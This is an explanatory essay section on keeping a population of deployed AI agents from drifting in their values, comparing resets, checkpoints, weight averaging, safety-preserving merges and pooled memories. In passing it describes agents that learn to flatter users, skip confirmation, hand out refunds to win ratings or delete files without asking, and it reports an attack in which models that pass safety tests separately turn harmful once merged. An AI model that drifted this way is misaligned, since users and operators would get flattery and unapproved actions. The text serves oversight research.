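Research on image classifiers gives the best measurements of what is lost in a reset. These classifiers keep adjusting their weights to new images after deployment, without the correct answers, and their errors can build up until they assign almost every image to a few categories. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) returned a classifier to its original weights at fixed intervals, counted in batches of 64 images.

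| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

The classifier needed about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a new kind of image noise, so resets every 125 steps interrupted its learning. Resetting too late reduced accuracy only slightly over this range. On a longer test of medium difficulty, however, the same learning method without resets ended with an average accuracy of 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for a classifier that never learned. Resets every 1,000 steps raised the average to 38.9%.

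Press and colleagues also tested CoTTA, a method that restores 0.1% of the weights at every step. By the formula for partial resets, its common offset should settle at 1,000 steps' worth of trend, the same as the peak under full resets every 1,000 steps. Yet CoTTA's accuracy on the medium test was only 7.7%. CoTTA and the full-reset method learn differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the resets, but it is a reason not to rely on the formula when errors cause further errors.

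Full resets at fixed times can lower accuracy in the short term even when they help overall. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) examined the 1,000-step schedule on the hardest version of the test. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and recovery took an average of 214 of the 1,000 steps before the next reset. The other resets raised accuracy by an average of 4.32 points. The average immediate effect was therefore a loss of about 2 points, and the schedule helped overall only because it prevented a later collapse.

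Lim and colleagues instead reset the classifier when it began predicting a few categories unusually often. They restored only the layers nearest the output, and restored more layers when the problem was more severe. They also added a method for recovering important knowledge after a reset. Harmful resets were almost as common, at 38%, but caused a loss of only 2.50 points and took 32 steps to recover from. Overall accuracy on the hardest test rose from 9.8% to 17.1%.

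A firm could likewise reset an agent only when its value score passes a limit. In the running example with noise alone, weekly tests with a limit of 3 points in either direction would reset each agent about once every 43 weeks and leave a typical spread of 1.3. Full resets on a fixed schedule would have to be about three times as frequent to keep the spread as small. However, the method depends on precise scores. If randomness in the answers gave each score a standard error of 4 points, about 45% of unchanged agents would exceed the limit on any given test.

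For a fixed schedule, the best interval depends on how much relearning costs. Suppose each reset costs c, and harm per week is h times an agent's squared distance from launch. With noise alone, the average weekly cost is c/T + hσ²T/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c/(hσ²)).

If relearning becomes four times as expensive, the firm should only double the interval between resets. A trend common to all the agents shortens the best interval, because the squared displacement it causes grows with the square of the time since the last reset.

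### All at once or in turn

Resetting all 1,000 agents in the same week makes the whole firm less competent at once. Resetting 100 of them each week spreads this loss over 10 weeks and lets the operator regularly compare newly reset agents with the others. If the reset agents score near zero for drift once they are back at work while the others don't, the drift was in the state that the reset removed. If they match the others within days, the reset didn't remove the source of the drift.

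Staggered resets work poorly when agents copy one another, because newly reset agents copy those still waiting for a reset. For example, a model might choose opinion A 60% of the time when others are evenly split. If 90% of the population holds opinion B, then under the conformity formula of De Marzo and colleagues with β = 2, a newly reset agent using that model would choose B 94% of the time. Resetting all agents together prevents this, but only if the operator also clears the old answers that the agents can see.

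### Launch or the latest approved checkpoint

Resetting agents to their launch version discards more learning as time passes. A firm may prefer to reset them to the latest checkpoint that passed its tests, which keeps what they learned before that checkpoint.

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning have faced a similar choice. They often penalise a model for moving too far from a fixed reference model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that a penalty strong enough to preserve the original model's range of good answers also keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits improvement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty increasingly dominated training until updates became very small. Both papers periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. They call this a reset, although it moves the reference forward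 and leaves the model unchanged.

*ARMOR* (2026) found that updating the reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better peak performance than never updating it. When training started from a checkpoint that had already deteriorated, the model improved but did not reach the level it reached from a good checkpoint. These papers test problem-solving, where the model is meant to move away from its starting point, but the same freedom also allows its values to drift.

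In the running example, a common trend adds 0.5 points between checkpoints. The smallest shift that Kaplan's 30 questions could reliably detect was about 3 points. A firm that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would therefore approve all of them, and its agents would be at +5 after ten approvals. If the firm compared every checkpoint with the launch copy instead, the test could reliably detect the shift by week 60. The firm can still reset its agents to a later checkpoint, as long as it approves checkpoints by comparing them with the launch copy.

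How the firm chooses the checkpoint also matters. If it picks one agent at random every 10 weeks and copies its state to all the others, that agent's private noise becomes a common shock of size 1.58. After ten rounds, the population mean is typically 5 points from launch, compared with 0.16 if the agents had been left to drift apart. The spread, meanwhile, never exceeds 1.58.

Copying the best performer shifts the population's values in a consistent direction if performance is correlated with the value score. The best of 1,000 agents typically performs 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is just 0.1, perhaps because agents that skip confirmation finish more jobs, that agent's value score will be about 0.5 points above average. Each round of copying would then move the whole population as far as the common trend does in ten weeks.

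## Averaging and merging agents

Copying one agent's state to all the others also copies that agent's private drift. An operator can avoid this by averaging what all the agents have learned. In each round, the agents start from the same state and learn separately for T weeks. The operator then averages their changes from the starting state, adds the average to that state and gives every agent the result.

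### Averaging every 10 weeks

Suppose that value scores average as simply as numbers. If every agent starts a round at A and agent i's score changes by d(i), they all finish the round at

A + (d(1) + … + d(N))/N.

Averaging sets every agent to the population mean just before the merge, so it removes the spread and leaves the mean where it was. With a common trend of m per week and independent weekly noise of standard deviation σ, the mean of N agents has moved by mt after t weeks, give or take σ√(t/N), as it would have without averaging. The spread starts at zero after each merge and grows to σ√T by the next one, T weeks later.

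With the running example's constants and a merge every 10 weeks, the spread never exceeds 0.5 × √10, or 1.58. By week 100, noise has typically moved the mean by 0.16, and the common trend has moved it by 5. The table shows an agent's typical distance from launch at week 100 when each term acts alone, under full resets every 10 weeks and under averaging every 10 weeks. Without resets or averaging, the distance would be 5 for every term.

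| Term | Just before a reset | Just before a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Individual tendencies | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Common trend | 0.5 | 5 |
| Common shocks | 1.58 | 5 |

Averaging controls independent drift almost as well as resets do, but has no effect on common drift. When noise and the trend act together, averaging gives the same result as resets that leave a biased shared store in place. Most agents stay under the danger line until about week 200, and then almost all cross it together.

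The advantage of merging over a reset is that the agents keep what they have learned in common. If all 1,000 agents have learned a lesson or picked up an error, it survives the merge in full, but if only one agent has, it shrinks to a thousandth of its size.

### Client drift and its correction

Federated learning has used such rounds for a decade. Its standard method, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Fed-SE* (2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents. The agents learn from their own attempts in separate environments, and a server combines their adapters. Their average task success was about 18% higher than with plain FedAvg.

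Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on its training examples. In each round of FedAvg, a server sends the current weights to N devices, called clients. Each client then takes H training steps of the form

new weights = old weights − γ × slope,

where the slope shows how the loss on a few of the client's own examples changes with the weights, and γ is the step size. The server averages the clients' final weights and starts the next round from there. The aim is to find the weights with the lowest average loss across all clients.

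FedAvg can miss this target when the clients have different data, because each client's weights move towards values that suit its own data. This movement is called client drift. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) prove in *SCAFFOLD* that client drift slows training even if every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients without noise.

Two clients with one weight each show the problem. The first has a loss of ½x², which is lowest at 0. The second has a loss of 2(x − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises four times as steeply. Their average loss is lowest at 8. With a step size of 0.1, FedAvg's result depends on the number of steps between merges.

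| Steps between merges | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where FedAvg settles | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

After one step, the second client has moved further because its loss is steeper, so the average reflects the difference in steepness. After 100 steps, both clients have reached their own best values, and the server averages 0 and 10 regardless of steepness. If both losses were equally steep, FedAvg would settle at the right value however many steps the clients took.

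SCAFFOLD corrects the individual steps. Each client keeps an estimate of its own usual slope, cᵢ, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. The client then replaces its slope g with

g − cᵢ + c.

This subtracts the part specific to the client and adds the part the clients share. In the example, accurate estimates would bring both clients to 8 even with 100 steps between merges.

In a population of agents, the same correction would remove individual tendencies but preserve the common trend, which is part of c. If users everywhere reward compliance, SCAFFOLD would bring the agents closer to the behaviour that users' combined ratings favour. It corrects clients that depart from a shared objective, so it can't fix a problem with the objective itself.

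### A bias from noise alone

FedAvg can also settle in the wrong place when all clients have the same kind of data. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, studied where FedAvg ends up on average if it keeps a fixed step size. For small steps and short rounds, its distance from the best weights is approximately

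(γ(H − 1)/2) × b_h + (γ/(2N)) × b_s.

The term with b_h comes from differences between clients and vanishes if the clients merge after every step. The term with b_s comes from gradient noise, the random error that arises when a client estimates a slope from only a few examples.

Noise can shift the average when the loss curves more on one side of its minimum than on the other. Suppose a weight's best value is 0 and the loss has slope x + 0.05x² at x. The slope is 2.2 at +2 and −1.8 at −2. Training therefore corrects a positive error faster than an equally large negative one, so the weight spends more time below 0 than above it.

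Once training has settled, the average slope must be zero, because otherwise the average weight would still be moving. The average of x must then equal −0.05 times the average of x². If noise keeps each client at a typical distance of 2 from the best value, the average of x² is 4 and the average weight is −0.2. Clients that never merge all have this same shift, so averaging the final weights of a thousand or a million of them would still give −0.2.

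Frequent merging reduces the shift. If the 1,000 clients merge after every step, the noise in their common weights has about a thousandth of the variance of a single client's noise, so the shift falls to about −0.0002. In longer rounds, each client drifts separately between merges, and its own noise has time to affect the shift. The formula for the bias therefore has smaller remaining terms that grow with the round length H and do not shrink as the number of clients rises.

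The noise bias is zero when the loss is an exact parabola, because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere and errors to the left and right cancel. It is also zero when the slopes contain no noise.

SCAFFOLD failed to remove this bias when Mangold and colleagues trained simple classifiers on ten clients with noisy data of the same kind. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* that SCAFFOLD keeps a small bias that adding clients does not reduce. It did help to train twice, once with step size γ and once with 2γ, and subtract the second result from twice the first. Doubling the step size roughly doubles the bias, so in the example the two runs would settle at −0.2 and −0.4, and 2 × (−0.2) − (−0.4) is zero.

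These proofs apply to losses with a single lowest point, unlike those of language models, and they measure distance from the best weights for a task, not from an agent's values at launch. They still show that identical clients with entirely private noise can all shift in the same direction. Refusal rates fell under symmetric noise for a similar reason, but there the asymmetry was in the scale that turned hidden scores into refusals.

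### Averaged weights and averaged values

Averaging agents' weights does not necessarily produce an agent with their average values. In the hidden-score example, symmetric noise lowered the average refusal rate from 99.3% to 92.4% but left the average hidden score unchanged. If averaging weights also averaged hidden scores, the merged agent's refusal rate would return to 99.3%.

Real models can behave much less predictably. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks. They then averaged the two copies' weights equally.

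| Model | Harm grades correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 |
| Average of the two trained models' results | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Model with averaged weights | 12.7 | 81.1 |

On jailbreaks, the two trained copies have value scores of −28 and +59, which average +16. The merged model scores +52, and it does worse than guessing at grading harm on a four-level scale.

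The two sets of changes hardly conflicted, since they were almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.011). But training on refusals, which used about 29 times as many examples, had changed each layer four to five times as much as the other training, so it dominated the average. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both copies on equal amounts of data, the merged model still refused 58.8% of jailbreaks, compared with an average of 38.9% for its parents, and graded only 10.5% of requests correctly. Among deployed agents, one with a heavy workload might similarly influence a merge more than the others, even if all are weighted equally.

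Averaging works best when the models start from the same weights and stay close together. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* describes averaging pairs of models that recognise handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the two had different random starts, but it had a lower loss than either original model when they had the same start and learned from different examples. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that separately trained networks can arrange the same internal features in different orders, so averaging mixes unrelated features. A shared start keeps the features aligned, which helps when averaging agents that began as copies of one model.

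Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage. If two trained models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of the averaged model exceeds their average loss by at most

(L/8) × |θ₁ − θ₂|²,

where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. If independent noise moves the agents' weights apart, the squared distance grows in proportion to time, so waiting four times as long between merges raises the limit fourfold. With individual tendencies it rises 16-fold. Frequent merges are therefore safer, at least for performance. The limit says nothing about a disposition that the loss does not measure.

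### Is a merge of safe models safe?

Merges of safe models can stay safe when no one has tampered with them. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of models fine-tuned from Llama 2 complied with almost no plainly harmful requests, although they inherited weaknesses from their common ancestor. But *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that pass safety tests individually but become dangerous when merged, with harmful responses rising from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. This is a deliberate worst case, so it provides little evidence of how often accidental drift would combine in this way. It does prove that operators have to test the merged model as well as each agent before the merge.

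Merging with a model that is already unsafe is a more ordinary danger. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite this paper as evidence that merging individually safe models can produce an unsafe one, whereas Choudhary and colleagues describe it as a study of one misaligned model among aligned ones. Hammoud and colleagues' subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the second reading better.

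### Merging towards a fixed reference

Merging can reduce common drift if one of the merged models has not drifted. For example, a partial reset, which moves every agent a fraction λ of the way back to its launch weights, reduces a shift that all the agents share. Averaging the drifted agents with one another can't do this, because none of them is still at its launch weights.

An operator can combine the two methods by averaging the agents every 10 weeks and then moving the result a quarter of the way back to launch. In the running example, the common offset levels off at 2.0, as it does with quarter resets alone. The spread never exceeds 1.58, compared with 2.39 without averaging.

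The launch copy needs a substantial weight in the merge. If the operator gives it the same weight as each of 1,000 agents, λ is 1/1,001 and the offset would not level off until it reached about 500 points, far beyond any real scale. With five agents, λ would be 1/6 and the offset would level off at 3 points.

The choice of reference model also matters. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) moved two instruction-tuned models back towards their pre-alignment base models, and they scored worse on a test of toxic language.

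*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) presents a more selective method for models that lose safety during fine-tuning. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get a direction associated with safety in every layer. It then uses a cosine to measure how closely each layer's fine-tuning changes follow that direction. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, it merges the layer with the same layer of a safe reference model. All other layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

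The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The three figures in each cell are for the original model, the fine-tuned model and the model after SafeMERGE.

| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 | 22.7 → 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 → 28.3 → 8.8 | 73.8 → 78.2 → 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 → 25.3 → 8.2 | 58.4 → 70.1 → 72.9 |
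| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 → 22.1 → 10.1 | 54.6 → 77.0 → 78.4 |

The method removed most or all of the increase in harmful responses while keeping nearly all of the gain in mathematics, which a uniform partial reset could not do. Three of the four models ended up safer than they were originally. This is possible because the reference is a version of the model with extra safety training, not the original model. Measured from launch, these three have drifted towards greater safety.

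Choosing the right layers was essential. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers of Llama 3.1 by the size of their changes instead of their direction, accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1% and the rate of harmful responses was still 17.4%. Size may be a poor guide because useful learning can cause large changes and even a small change can weaken refusals.

Roy and colleagues' AlignMerge method builds a similar preference into the merge itself. It looks for weights close to those of the specialised models but penalises movement away from an aligned reference in directions that affect safety. In their two-dimensional illustration, the penalty for a step in a sensitive direction is nine times that for an equal step in an insensitive one. They report better alignment scores than ordinary merging in five model families. In a drifting population, however, both methods protect only the dispositions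 that somebody has thought to measure, so a shift towards flattery might pass through a merge that protects refusals.

### Pooled memories

Averaging weights can't combine lessons that agents keep in written notes. An operator can collect all the agents' notes in one store, but contradictory notes don't cancel as positive and negative numbers do. If one agent has learned to ask before deleting files and another has learned to delete them without asking, the store contains both lessons, and the program that searches it determines which one an agent sees.

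Pooling agents' notes can spread an error that averaging would dilute. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has learned that refunds bring high ratings, and its value score has fallen by 40 points. Averaging the scores would lower everyone's by 0.04 points. But if that agent's note is the only one about refunds in the pool, every agent that receives a refund request may retrieve it and follow it in full.

The operator could accept only lessons that several agents have recorded independently. This would exclude lessons that only one agent learned by accident, but also useful discoveries that only one agent made. It would still accept a bad lesson that many agents had each learned from the same reward, and that lesson would look well supported because so many agents had recorded it.

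### Medians and trimmed means

For numerical changes, an operator can limit the influence of outliers by using the median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The table shows these methods applied to 1,000 agents, some of which have fallen to −40 while the rest are still at zero. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest 10%.

| Share of agents at −40 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
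|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 18% | −7.2 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 45% | −18.0 | −17.5 | 0 |
| 55% | −22.0 | −22.5 | −40 |
| 98% | −39.2 | −40 | −40 |

Merging agents by taking the median removes the error completely if fewer than half of them share it, but spreads it to all of them if more than half do. In the earlier example of customers teaching agents a bad lesson, each agent has a 2% chance of learning it every week, so about 45% have learned it by week 30 and 55% by week 40. A first merge at week 30 would return every agent to zero, while a first merge at week 40 would move every agent to −40. Merging every 10 weeks from the start would keep the population at zero, because only about 18% of agents would learn the lesson between merges.

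Neither method helps against a steady common trend, because the trend moves the median as far as the mean. With bell-shaped noise, the median is also slightly less precise than the mean. In the running example, noise would move the population by about 0.20 points by week 100 if agents were merged by medians, compared with 0.16 if they were merged by means.

These examples treat an agent's values as one number. An operator who takes the median of each weight separately might create a combination of weights that no agent ever had. Some voting methods also give some agents more influence than others. TIES, one of the methods Choudhary and colleagues tested, sets the direction of each weight's change by a vote in which larger changes count for more. The refusal model won 73.5% of the conflicts, and the merged model graded only 0.6% of requests correctly.

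### The merge as a shared channel

Every merge gives all the agents the same new state, so a faulty merge is a common shock. If the merging method has a consistent bias, it produces a common trend. A method that lowered every agent's value score by 0.2 points each time would lower it by 2 points over ten merges, even if the agents' own learning had no common direction.

Merging also removes differences between agents that could have exposed an error. Suppose three agents review each command, and each agent overlooks 10% of dangerous commands. All three will overlook the same dangerous command once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if merging has made their errors identical. As merging raises the correlation between agents' errors towards 1, a large population provides little more evidence than a single agent.

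Operators can keep some of this evidence by saving every agent's state before each merge. The saved states show which agents moved unusually far, and whether the same ones do so in every round. Operators can also use them to undo a merge that goes wrong.

An operator can test the merge directly by keeping some agents out of it permanently. In the running example, the operator could leave out 100 agents at random and merge the other 900. If averaging worked as it does in the four-term model, the two groups' means would stay close, and their difference at week 100 would have a standard error of about 0.53 points, ignoring measurement error. A gap of much more than 1 point would suggest that the merging itself is moving the population. The 100 separate agents would still have a spread of 5 points, so about two of them would be past +10 from noise alone, and the operator would have to watch all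 100 more closely than the merged agents.
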